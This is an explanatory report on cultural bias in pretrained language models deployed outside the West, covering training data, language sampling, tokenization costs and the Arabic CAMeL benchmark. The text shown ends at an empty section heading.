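# Cultural bias in pretrained language models used outside the West, and how to detect it before deployment

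## Pretrained language models and what cultural bias in them means

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large collection of text, before it is given a particular task. Organisations build decision systems on these models, such as software that removes social media posts, sends citizens' complaints to the right office, or scores job applicants. Cultural bias in these systems is a systematic difference in accuracy, treatment or default assumptions that disadvantages people or content from one culture. Researchers worry about it most for societies outside North America and Western Europe, because so much of the models' training text is in English or comes from the West.

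### How a language model becomes a decision system

Pretraining needs no human labels, only text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by masked-word prediction. The training program picks about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the network's weights so that it gives the original tokens a higher probability. If $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ the passage with its gaps, training lowers the quantity

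$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

If a network's training text mentions toast far more often than akara, a Nigerian bean fritter, the network lowers $L$ by giving toast a higher probability than akara in the sentence "She had ___ for breakfast". The formula does not distinguish a rule of grammar from the eating habits of one country, and the network learns both in the same way.

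The original BERT was an English model. Google's multilingual version, mBERT, was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R, which Facebook researchers published in 2019, was trained on web text in 100. RoBERTa, Facebook's retraining of BERT on more English text, and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, also turn up often.

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are first trained to predict the next word instead. The formula is nearly the same, except that the network receives only the tokens before $x_i$ and predicts every token in turn. Developers then train these models further to follow instructions.

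A base model, as it comes out of pretraining, produces probabilities over words, which are no use to a complaints office as they stand. Fine-tuning turns a BERT-type model into a classifier. The network condenses the input text into a list of numbers, $h$, and the engineer adds a small classification layer that computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

one probability for each label. (Softmax rescales a set of scores so that they are positive and add up to one.) Training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$ and usually changes the base model's own weights as well. With a multilingual model the labels need not be in the language of use, and teams often fine-tune on English examples and run the classifier elsewhere.

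To prompt a chat model, the engineer writes the task and the permitted labels into the input, perhaps with a few solved examples, and reads the label from the model's answer. Prompting does not change the model's weights.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares the two approaches on four English benchmarks, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT for one and prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other. The scores below are macro F1 in per cent. For each label, F1 combines the share of the system's assignments that were right with the share of true cases it caught. Macro F1 averages these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

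| Benchmark | Best fine-tuned score | Best prompted score | Cost per million texts, fine-tuned | Cost per million texts, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Phrases from film reviews | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

Newer chat models would probably score higher, and the comparison covers only English. The older kind of classifier is still used largely because chat models cost tens to hundreds of times more.

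Organisations in 2026 use both kinds of model, sometimes in one pipeline. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash uses fast in-house models to filter the obvious messages and a large language model to handle the subtle ones. Meta is relying more heavily on the large models. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company wants AI to take over more than 90% of review work for certain formats by the end of the year.

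A new type in between is the "decision model", which gives probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Several companies have released such models since September 2026. *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a similar model from the firm Musubi that applies a plain-English moderation policy to a message and returns a yes or no in under 50 milliseconds. Musubi designed it to match the cost and speed of the AI classifiers that moderate most social platforms.

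Download counts indicate that BERT-type models are still heavily used. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) covers the fifty most downloaded publishers on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Text encoders, the family that includes BERT, accounted for over 45% of these publishers' downloads, compared with 9.5% for text-generating decoders. BERT made up 64% of Google's downloads. By mid-2026, models with fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable weights) still accounted for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's figures. These counts exclude requests sent to chat models over the internet, and many encoders are used for search rather than classification, so the number of decisions made using BERT-type models is unknown.

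### Three forms of cultural bias

The simplest form of cultural bias is lower accuracy on local text. A Lagos resident who writes "NEPA has taken light" is reporting a power cut, because NEPA was the state electricity company. A model that sorts complaints, if trained on little Nigerian English, may file the message under theft or street lamps. Lagos residents then get worse service than Londoners, even though the message mentions no ethnic group or religion and nobody has treated its writer with hostility.

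Something like this may be happening at Meta. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported that employees told the Guardian in November that the company's AI moderators have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests its more advanced systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average. These accounts could both be true, because an average over all languages can improve while the error rate in Amharic gets worse, if few of the cases are in Amharic.

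A system can also treat otherwise identical content differently depending on which group it mentions or suggests. A moderation filter that passes "My neighbour is a Lutheran" and flags "My neighbour is a Muslim" has this fault. So does a hiring screen that lowers a candidate's score when the name changes from Oliver to Abdullahi.

When the input leaves something open, a model may also fill it in with a Western default where a local one would fit. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reviews twenty papers on the subject, one of which gives the example of a model that suggests drinking alcohol after prayer, contrary to Arab values. In another study from the same review, Nimo and colleagues tested medical models on more than 130 pairs of an African country and a traditional remedy, and the models kept defaulting to Western treatments. It is less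 clear whether this is a bias, because a doctor might welcome the default where trials support the Western drug but object to it where the patient had asked about local practice.

A hiring experiment shows why it is useful to distinguish these. Rao and colleagues had language models score interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. Swapping in names that signal caste or religion made no difference by itself. The Indian candidates still got lower scores, and the gap was associated with features of their English such as vocabulary range and sentence complexity. A company that tested only for name effects would have approved the system. It is unclear how much of the gap is unfair, since the two groups may differ in other ways. But if the job does not require complex sentences, a system that rewards them is partly measuring how close a candidate's English is to British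 English.

### Harm by portrayal and harm by denied opportunity

The survey *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) distinguishes representational harm from allocational harm. Representational harm covers stereotypes, negative associations and the failure to acknowledge a group at all. Allocational harm is the unequal distribution of resources and opportunities, such as job interviews, loans or answers to complaints. It can include a model performing worse in low-resource languages.

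A chatbot that keeps writing Nigerian characters as fraudsters harms Nigerians by how it portrays them, even if it isn't used to decide anyone's application. A system that sorts messages can cause harm without portraying anyone, for example by misfiling a report of a power cut because it is written in Nigerian English, which leaves a street without power.

Research on bias in multilingual and non-English models has looked almost entirely at harms of portrayal. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 articles from before 2025 and found that they analysed only these harms. They suggest this is because most non-English languages lack labelled data and so have few or no predictive systems that allocate anything. That explanation now looks doubtful, because a team with no labelled data in Hausa can fine-tune a model on English data or prompt a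 chat model without any labels, and Meta already uses automated systems to moderate posts in languages other than English. The lack of studies is not evidence that denied opportunities are rare.

### The dispute over definitions

Much of this research never defines culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers and found no explicit definition in any of them. Instead, the choice of dataset determines which aspects of culture a study covers. Most papers use a region or language as a proxy for a culture, then test one facet of it, such as food or moral values. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider this sensible because culture is so hard to define, but they want researchers to be open about it. A team that tests a model on Indonesian dishes learns how it handles that subject, but not whether it suits Indonesia.

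Bhandari's criticism of the literature is too harsh on bias, though not on culture. Fifteen of the twenty papers reviewed gave a concrete definition of bias, although Bhandari says the literature fails to define it accurately. The papers' reasoning was weaker. Only nine made clear why the behaviour they called biased was wrong, and twelve named the people directly affected vaguely or not at all. These counts come from one reader's coding of a small sample, so the exact shares don't deserve much weight.

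How bias is defined determines what a test can detect. Gamboa and colleagues define it as any inequality across social groups in what a model generates or how well it performs. This definition covers the Lagos complaint but fits the medical example poorly, because the models there may give every user the same answer and are criticized for doing so.

"Western" and "non-Western" are coarse labels too. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the contrast sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many different cultural groups as anywhere else. They keep it because it is useful in practice, since almost all the studies they read found that models did better on Western culture or on English. "Non-Western" is the coarser label, as it groups Seoul, Kano and Jakarta together. Gamboa and colleagues split the existing bias tests by language and counted 376. Thirty were in Chinese, more than in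 any other language they counted, and none were in Hausa or Javanese. Even a single country can be too large a unit. One Indonesian study in Adilazuarda and colleagues' survey covered only the Jakarta region, on the grounds that a general national culture is hard to define.

The categories in the tests also don't transfer well to other countries. English-language tests leave out caste, which matters a great deal in India. Researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race into ethnicity and nationality because the American category did not fit.

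### Measuring the base model or the finished system

Engineers can test for bias before or after they build the decision system. Intrinsic tests examine what the base model associates with a group, such as whether it completes "The Nigerian man is a ___" with worse words than it offers for a Norwegian. Extrinsic tests examine the finished system's decisions. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* notes that researchers have focused on intrinsic tests, although several studies found a lack of correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic results.

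The classification formula shows how bias in the base model can differ from bias in the finished system's decisions. Suppose that changing a name from Norwegian to Nigerian moves the network's summary of a text from $h$ to $h + \delta$. The scores that go into the softmax then change by $W\delta$. If $W$ gives that direction no weight, the decision stays the same, even when $\delta$ is large and carries a stereotype. But even a small $\delta$ can change the decision if $W$ weights it heavily. Fine-tuning also alters the network that produces $h$, so a $\delta$ measured beforehand may no longer exist. A team that checks only the base model can therefore approve a harmful system or reject a harmless one.

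A finished system is harder to test when it is a prompted chat model. Valdes Gonzalez points out that the provider can change the model behind its interface and that many interfaces return only an answer, whereas a fine-tuned classifier gives a probability for every label and stays fixed until its owner changes it. If changing a name in a post raises the probability of "hateful" from 0.30 to 0.45, an engineer with a fine-tuned classifier can see the shift before the label changes. With only the label, the engineer would not notice the effect until it was large enough to get a post removed. Earlier test results may also no longer apply, because the provider may have changed the model since.

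## What the training text contains and leaves out

A base model's associations come from its training text, and BERT's training text was almost all English. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words from BooksCorpus, a collection of 7,185 self-published novels. Other languages got in only by accident. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual* (2022) puts the largest at 0.01% of BERT's training data and 0.15% of RoBERTa's.

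An English corpus could in principle describe Kano or Jakarta well. English Wikipedia covers the whole world, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that an Anglo-American perspective dominates it. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are figures in Christianity and one is Queen Victoria.

Google chose mBERT's languages by the size of their Wikipedias, according to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*. *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) lists the English file at 15.5 GB, about 1,550 times the size of the 10 MB Yoruba file. Hausa, which has some 94 million speakers, was not among the languages chosen. File size is also a poor guide to how much people have written. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, was about as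 large as the Japanese one and at least eight times the size of the Hindi one, because a computer program wrote most of its articles.

XLM-R's web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, used one snapshot of the archive for English and twelve for every other language, which reduced English to about an eighth of the text. The Common Crawl text had 248 million tokens of Mongolian, compared with 6 million in Wikipedia.

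When Conneau and colleagues trained single-language models on only the Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias, the models did about as well as networks with no pretraining. Switching to the larger web text raised their accuracy by up to ten points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers estimated that a BERT-type model needs at least a few hundred megabytes of training text, and XLM-R's Hausa text only just reaches that minimum.

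### The languages and places of web text

English still dominates the web, accounting for nearly half of all web addresses according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists language shares for a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2025. The table shows some of these shares beside the amount of text in each language in XLM-R's corpus.

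| Language | Speakers (millions) | Text in XLM-R's corpus (GiB) | Share of Common Crawl, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 300.8 | 44.8% |
| German | 134 | 66.6 | 6.0% |
| Indonesian | 252 | 148.3 | 0.95% |
| Hindi | 609 | 20.2 | 0.19% |
| Catalan | 9 | 10.1 | 0.17% |
| Swahili | 87 | 1.6 | 0.010% |
| Amharic | 60 | 0.8 | 0.0033% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.3 | 0.0027% |

The number of people who speak a language explains little of how much web text it has. Catalan has almost as much web text as Hindi, which has nearly seventy times as many speakers. Basque, with under a million speakers, has eleven times as much as Hausa.

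Software can label a page's language much more easily than its subject, so the places that the text is about are harder to count. The evidence on them is older and mostly indirect. Gururangan and colleagues looked at OpenWebText, a public copy of the web corpus behind GPT-2, an early text-generating model. Its most common sources included the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times, and 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. Such a corpus includes text about Nigeria, but foreign correspondents probably wrote more of it than Nigerians did.

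### Writing that quality filters remove

Developers don't train on a raw web crawl, because much of it is spam, computer code and repeated legal notices. Many use a quality filter to decide which pages to keep. The filter for GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, was a simple classifier. Its developers trained it to tell trusted text (Wikipedia, books and popular web articles) from random web pages. It gives each page the score

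$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

where $x$ records the words and short phrases on the page and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A phrase that is common in the trusted text and rare elsewhere raises the score. Nothing in the formula measures whether a page is true or well argued.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest when the researchers held the others constant. A doubling of local home values, or a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population, went with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

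Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the filter mostly measured resemblance to the trusted sources.

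The newspapers were all American and in English, so any conclusion about other countries is an extrapolation. A Lagos newspaper in formal English might pass the filter easily. A forum post in Nigerian Pidgin about where to buy akara would probably score poorly, because it is informal, about food, and uses phrases that are rare in Wikipedia and American books. If the filter removes most posts like it, the model loses text from which it could have learned what akara is.

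Whether developers need such filters is unsettled. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists MassiveText, RefinedWeb and Dolma as large corpora built without them. Filtering can also favour English even when it removes no pages in other languages. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) built a BERT-type model for 1,833 languages. They made English 10% to 34% of the training text, depending on the stage, compared with 5.7% for mT5, an earlier multilingual model. They raised the share because the best filtered web text exists only in English.

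### How developers rebalance languages

If developers drew training text in proportion to its volume, XLM-R would have seen about a thousand English tokens for every Hausa one. They usually flatten the proportions instead. If $n_i$ is the amount of text in language $i$, the training program draws from that language with probability

$$q_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the proportions stay as they are, and at $\alpha = 0$ every language gets an equal share. Suppose one of two languages has 100 times as much text as the other. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the larger language's weight is $100^{0.3} \approx 4$ and the smaller one's is 1, so the smaller language gets $1/(4+1)$, or about 20%, of the samples.

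The extra samples come from the same small amount of text, so each passage in the smaller language is sampled $100^{1-\alpha}$ times as often as each passage in the larger one.

| Exponent α | Smaller language's share of samples | How often each of its passages comes up, relative to the larger language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 time |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 20% | 25 times |

Google used a sampling exponent of 0.7 for mBERT, and Conneau and colleagues used 0.3 for XLM-R. With XLM-R's token counts, an exponent of 0.3 cuts the ratio of English to Hausa samples from about 1,000:1 to about 8:1, so each Hausa passage comes up roughly 125 times as often as each English one.

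Conneau and colleagues tried different exponents and found that higher values gave better results in English and French, while lower values helped Swahili and Urdu. They settled on 0.3 because it gave the best overall performance, but a team that cares only about Swahili might choose a lower value.

Marone and colleagues lowered the exponent during training. They began with 60 languages at 0.7, expanded to 110 at 0.5, and added the remaining 1,700 or so at 0.3 for the last stretch. By then the network had learned from related languages, so it needed less text in each new one (their example is learning Icelandic first and then quickly learning Faroese). This let them limit training to about five passes over the smallest collections. Adding the new languages late roughly doubled performance on them.

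Repeating passages adds no cultural content. In the training formula for BERT, showing a passage $k$ times multiplies its contribution to the total by $k$. This extra training on existing sentences can help with grammar and common words, but a dish that no Hausa passage mentions still contributes $k \times 0 = 0$. If the only account of a festival comes from a visiting tourist, repetition reinforces that account.

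Wu and Dredze's results for mBERT show the limits of rebalancing. They fine-tuned the model to find the names of people, places and organisations in 99 languages. In the 30% of languages with the smallest Wikipedias, it did much worse than an older method that didn't use BERT, and for the very smallest it was more than ten points behind. Those languages also had few labelled examples, so scarce pretraining text may not be the only cause. Sharing the model with a hundred other languages doesn't seem to be the problem, because the separate models they trained for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba did worse than mBERT.

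### Text in a language is not always about its speakers

The number of Hausa tokens in the training text gives only a rough idea of how much a model could have learned about Hausa speakers, because a web page in Hausa may be a translated story about the US Congress, and a novel set in Kano may be in English. Collecting much more text may not help if it covers the wrong subjects. Researchers who examined six Arabic corpora found a Western slant in some of them, including Wikipedia.

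A model's skill in a language doesn't guarantee familiarity with its speakers' values either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compares chat models' answers with survey data on public opinion in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better in the languages they handled better, but this relationship wasn't consistent across model families. All four languages come from Europe and have plenty of text, so the result may not apply to Hausa or Amharic.

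### Which countries models mention when none is named

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which countries chat models choose when a question doesn't specify one. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, such as "What values shape family life?", and translated them into 24 languages. They put the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with instructions to be brief and to choose a place themselves. Another model then extracted the countries from the answers. The extraction was 98% accurate in a hand check of 264 answers, which covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque.

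Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. Among other countries, Japan was the most frequent choice for five models and the United States for two, with the two countries tied for Gemini. These results fit poorly with the usual picture of a simple Western bias.

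The countries the models mentioned depended heavily on the language of the question. In English, the eight models gave 10,560 answers and mentioned Japan 2,893 times, the United States 2,028 times and India 695 times. In Hausa, about half the answers concerned a country where Hausa is an official language, and Japan came up only 30 times. But 31% of the Hausa answers named no identifiable place. The models also mentioned fewer countries in Hausa, 49 on average against 157 in English. Across the 24 languages, the models tended to mention more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

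A person in Kano can get answers about quite different places depending on whether they ask the same question in Hausa or English. Many people in Nigeria and India use English for official business, so a system that works well in the local language may still answer with places in Japan or America when they write to it in English.

The instruction to choose a place makes the results harder to interpret. Someone asked to pick any country might pick an interesting one, and a model's choice likewise doesn't necessarily reflect a default assumption that its user lives there. The number of mentions also doesn't measure accuracy, so the many answers about Japan could be full of tourist clichés.

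### What changes after pretraining

The researchers then compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They tested eight pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, using only the English questions. The table gives each model's averages over the 1,320 questions.

| | Base models | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
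| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of China | 70 | 97 |
| Mentions of Egypt | 22 | 14 |
| Answers with no usable place | 243 | 13 |
| Number of countries mentioned | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness of mentions (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Evenness here is normalised entropy. If $p_c$ is country $c$'s share of all mentions and $K$ is the number of countries, it equals

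$$-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is 1 when every country gets the same number of mentions and 0 when one country gets them all. It fell in seven of the eight pairs, even though the models named more countries on average. They mentioned many new countries once or twice and came back to the United States and Japan again and again.

Instruction training can reverse a base model's preferences, not just exaggerate them. The smaller Llama base model mentioned India 200 times and Japan 164 times, but after instruction training it mentioned India 121 times and Japan 407 times. Both Gemma models also switched from India to Japan. China's average rose only because of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes. Mentions of China went up in all three Qwen models and down in the other five models, so the developer's choices probably matter.

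OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of their models, which makes it possible to compare them at different stages of training. Their instruction training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate sample answers to many kinds of request. In the largest OLMo model, mentions of Japan rose from 61 to 361 at this step, then fell to 221 after the remaining training. Mentions of the United States rose from 216 to 390, then fell to 368. In all the OLMo models, evenness dropped most during supervised fine-tuning, and later training did little to restore it.

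The comparison is imperfect because base models don't reliably answer questions. The researchers had to show them worked examples first, and the models still failed to name a usable place 18% of the time. The United States and Japan still dominated when three instruction-trained OLMo models were given the same examples, so the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain everything. It is less clear whether the pattern holds outside English.

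If it does, checking the pretraining corpus won't be enough to predict how a chat model treats local subjects. Two models could learn from the same web text and end up with different default countries because their developers used different sample answers. The problem may also be easier to fix, since rewriting sample answers takes far less work than finding another hundred gigabytes of Hausa text. BERT-type models don't get instruction training, but the labelled examples used to fine-tune them can also introduce bias. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the sample answers, so the source of the preference for Japan is unknown. They also did not test whether that preference affects practical tasks, such as sorting a complaint from Kano.

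## Why models misread local names, places and foods

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens for a language model. Before pretraining, developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary, its list of permitted tokens, by counting which strings are common in a sample of text. So how the tokenizer splits the name of a Nigerian dish or a Syrian village depends on how often the name's letters appeared together in that sample.

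### How a tokenizer splits words

Most chat models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters (or bytes, the units in which computers store them) and counts every pair of neighbours in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and counts again. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, at roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens in recent chat models. BERT and XLM-R use other procedures, but these also favour frequent strings.

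Suppose a sample contains "toast" 1,000 times and "akara" three times. Each pair of adjacent pieces in "toast" occurs 1,000 times, so the first four merges join its letters into one token. The pairs in "akara" occur only three times, so if the vocabulary is full after those four merges, "akara" stays in five pieces.

In practice, English supplies much of the sample, so English words use up many of the merges. Somide (2026) notes in *The African Language Tax* that text in a script the vocabulary barely covers can break down into single bytes. A Latin letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three, so a four-character Amharic word can become twelve tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't help because it doesn't change the vocabulary.

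### What the extra tokens cost

Somide counted the tokens per word in professional translations of the same sentences. The last three columns show each language's count divided by the English count.

| Language | Tokens per word, GPT-5 | Ratio to English, GPT-5 | Ratio to English, GPT-4 | Ratio to English, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 1.74 | 1.51 |
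| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 9.68 | 2.47 |
| Bambara, in N'Ko script | 10.86 | 8.92 | 8.82 | 8.73 |

The number of tokens a model needs per word depends heavily on the script. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Bambara, a language of Mali, takes 2.41 tokens per word when written in Latin letters, less than a quarter of the figure for the N'Ko script. The developer's choices matter too. For Amharic, Google's Gemma 4 uses a third as many tokens per word as GPT-5.

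Somide treats these ratios as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, which is correct only if a translation has as many words as the English. Amharic often expresses in one word what English needs several to say. If 1,000 English words became 700 Amharic ones, the Amharic text would use about five times as many tokens as the English, not seven.

A better measure compares whole translated sentences. If $T(x)$ is the number of tokens in a sentence, the tokenization premium of language $L$ over $n$ pairs of translations is

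$$P_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{T(x_i^{L})}{T(x_i^{\text{English}})}.$$

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures this premium on 997 sentence pairs. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but less than half as many as English with mBERT's. The mBERT figure is probably the result of a fault. A tokenizer that lacks a script may replace a long stretch of text with a single "unknown" token, as *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains. If mBERT's tokenizer did this to Shan, the network received almost none of the text. Engineers should count unknown tokens before they trust a low premium.

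Languages written in the Latin alphabet can have a high tokenization premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba had the highest premium of any language tested with GPT-4o's tokenizer, perhaps because it uses many accent marks and there is little Yoruba text online. The paper also found that Bengali had a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o and about 4.5 with Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models that are free to download. A team that runs a free model on its own computers to save money may lose part of the saving to the extra tokens.

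Companies charge for chat models by the token, so text that splits into more tokens costs more. It also takes longer to process and fills more of the model's window, the maximum it can take in at once. By Somide's count, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words, 57,000 Yoruba words or 14,000 Amharic words. Many BERT-type models stop at 512 tokens. A classifier built on one of them would read only the first 57 words of an Amharic complaint if its tokenizer were as unsuited to the language as GPT-5's.

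In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are less accurate when words are split into more tokens. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions on five subjects in 16 African languages, and for each model and subject fitted a line relating accuracy to tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downwards. Twenty-four slopes were statistically significant, 12 of them even after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

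It is unclear how much of that loss comes from splitting words into many tokens. The 50 lines reuse the same 16 languages, so they aren't 50 independent confirmations. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, and Lundin and colleagues did not separate the two effects. In their results, the DeepSeek models R1 and V3 scored within two points in English, but R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 67% in the African languages and V3 scored 54%. Both models use the same tokenizer, so heavy splitting evidently doesn't put a fixed ceiling on accuracy.

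Developers can reduce the imbalance when they build a model. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) mentions a version of byte-pair encoding that chooses merges to favour languages with high token counts. Other developers have dropped the vocabulary altogether. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites CANINE, which reads characters, and ByT5, which reads bytes. Both treat every language's words alike, but they make inputs longer for all languages.

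### Arab and Western entities in Arabic text

Token counts measure how well a vocabulary fits a language, but not whether a model handles a local dish as well as a foreign one substituted into the same sentence. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduces CAMeL, a benchmark that tests this in Arabic.

They collected 20,368 cultural entities of eight types: people's names, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, football clubs and places of worship. Some came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find the rest, they searched Arabic web pages for phrases such as "sister named" and took the words that followed. Two native speakers then labelled the results as Arab or Western and discarded any that were neither.

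The researchers took the sentences from Twitter and replaced the entity in each tweet with a gap. This gave them 250 contexts that only an Arab entity fits, such as one about praying in ___ during Ramadan, and 378 neutral ones that any entity fits. They chose recent tweets to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

Their Cultural Bias Score measures how often a model gives a Western entity a higher probability than an Arab one in the same gap. For a context $c$, Arab entities $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and Western entities $b_1,\dots,b_M$ of the same type,

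$$\mathrm{CBS}(c) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[P(b_j \mid c) > P(a_i \mid c)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The final score averages this over all contexts.

Suppose that in the context "For lunch I cooked an Arab dish, ___" a model gives kabsa a probability of 0.004, makloube 0.001, lasagne 0.002 and risotto 0.0005. The Western dish is more probable in one of the four comparisons between an Arab and a Western dish (lasagne against makloube), so the score is 1/4, or 25%. The size of the margin doesn't affect the score, which would still be 25% if the model gave kabsa a probability of 0.4.

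Only Arab entities fit the Arab contexts, so a good model should score close to 0% there, but none of the models came near that. The table shows four typical results, averaged over all entity types.

| Model | Score in Arab contexts | Score in neutral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| ARBERT (trained only on Arabic) | 46% | 48% |
| mBERT | 49% | 50% |
| XLM-R, large version | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 61% |

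A model that ranked the entities at random would score 50%, and most of the averages are close to that. Naous and colleagues read these scores as a preference for Western entities, which is too strong a conclusion for most of the models. GPT-3.5 did lean towards the West, as did BLOOM, a large multilingual model that scored 63%. The better evidence of failure is that explicitly mentioning Arab culture changed no model's average by more than about three points, so the models mostly made little use of the cue.

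The averages also hide large differences between types of entity. In the Arab contexts, the large XLM-R ranked a church above a mosque in 84% of comparisons, but a Western woman's name above an Arab one in only 39%. Giving the models a few Arab examples beforehand lowered most scores, while adding the tag "[Arab]" had little effect.

### Errors in recognising names and judging sentiment

The score reflects probabilities in a base model, which may not matter when the model performs a task. Naous and colleagues therefore also tested two tasks, filling the Arab contexts with either Arab or Western entities and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged.

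In name recognition, a system marks which words refer to people or places. A complaints office might use it to find the street in a message. Most models recognized Western names better, by around five F1 points for people and up to 20 for places.

To test sentiment analysis, the researchers fine-tuned BERT-type models on Arabic hotel reviews and gave the text-generating models five solved examples. Nearly all the models wrongly labelled more sentences as negative when the entity was Arab than when it was Western, but there was no clear pattern in the sentences they wrongly labelled as positive. F1 scores for the Arab and Western sentences were almost equal, so a team that compared only F1 scores would have missed the problem.

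The researchers also asked chat models, in Arabic, for a story about a character with each first name. For each adjective, they calculated an odds ratio by dividing its odds of appearing in the stories about Western-named characters by its odds in the stories about Arab-named ones. A ratio below 1 means the adjective is more typical of the Arab stories. If "poor" made up 10 of 1,000 adjectives in the Western stories and 40 of 1,000 in the Arab ones, the ratio would be $(10/990)/(40/960) \approx 0.24$.

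In every model the researchers examined, "poor" was more typical of stories about men with Arab names, many of which began with a birth into a poor and modest family. "Wealthy" was more typical of stories about men with Western names. Words for traditional values also appeared more often with Arab names. The researchers looked only at the 50 adjectives most skewed toward each group and picked out those that matched known stereotypes, so the results illustrate the bias but don't measure how common it is.

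### The six Arabic corpora

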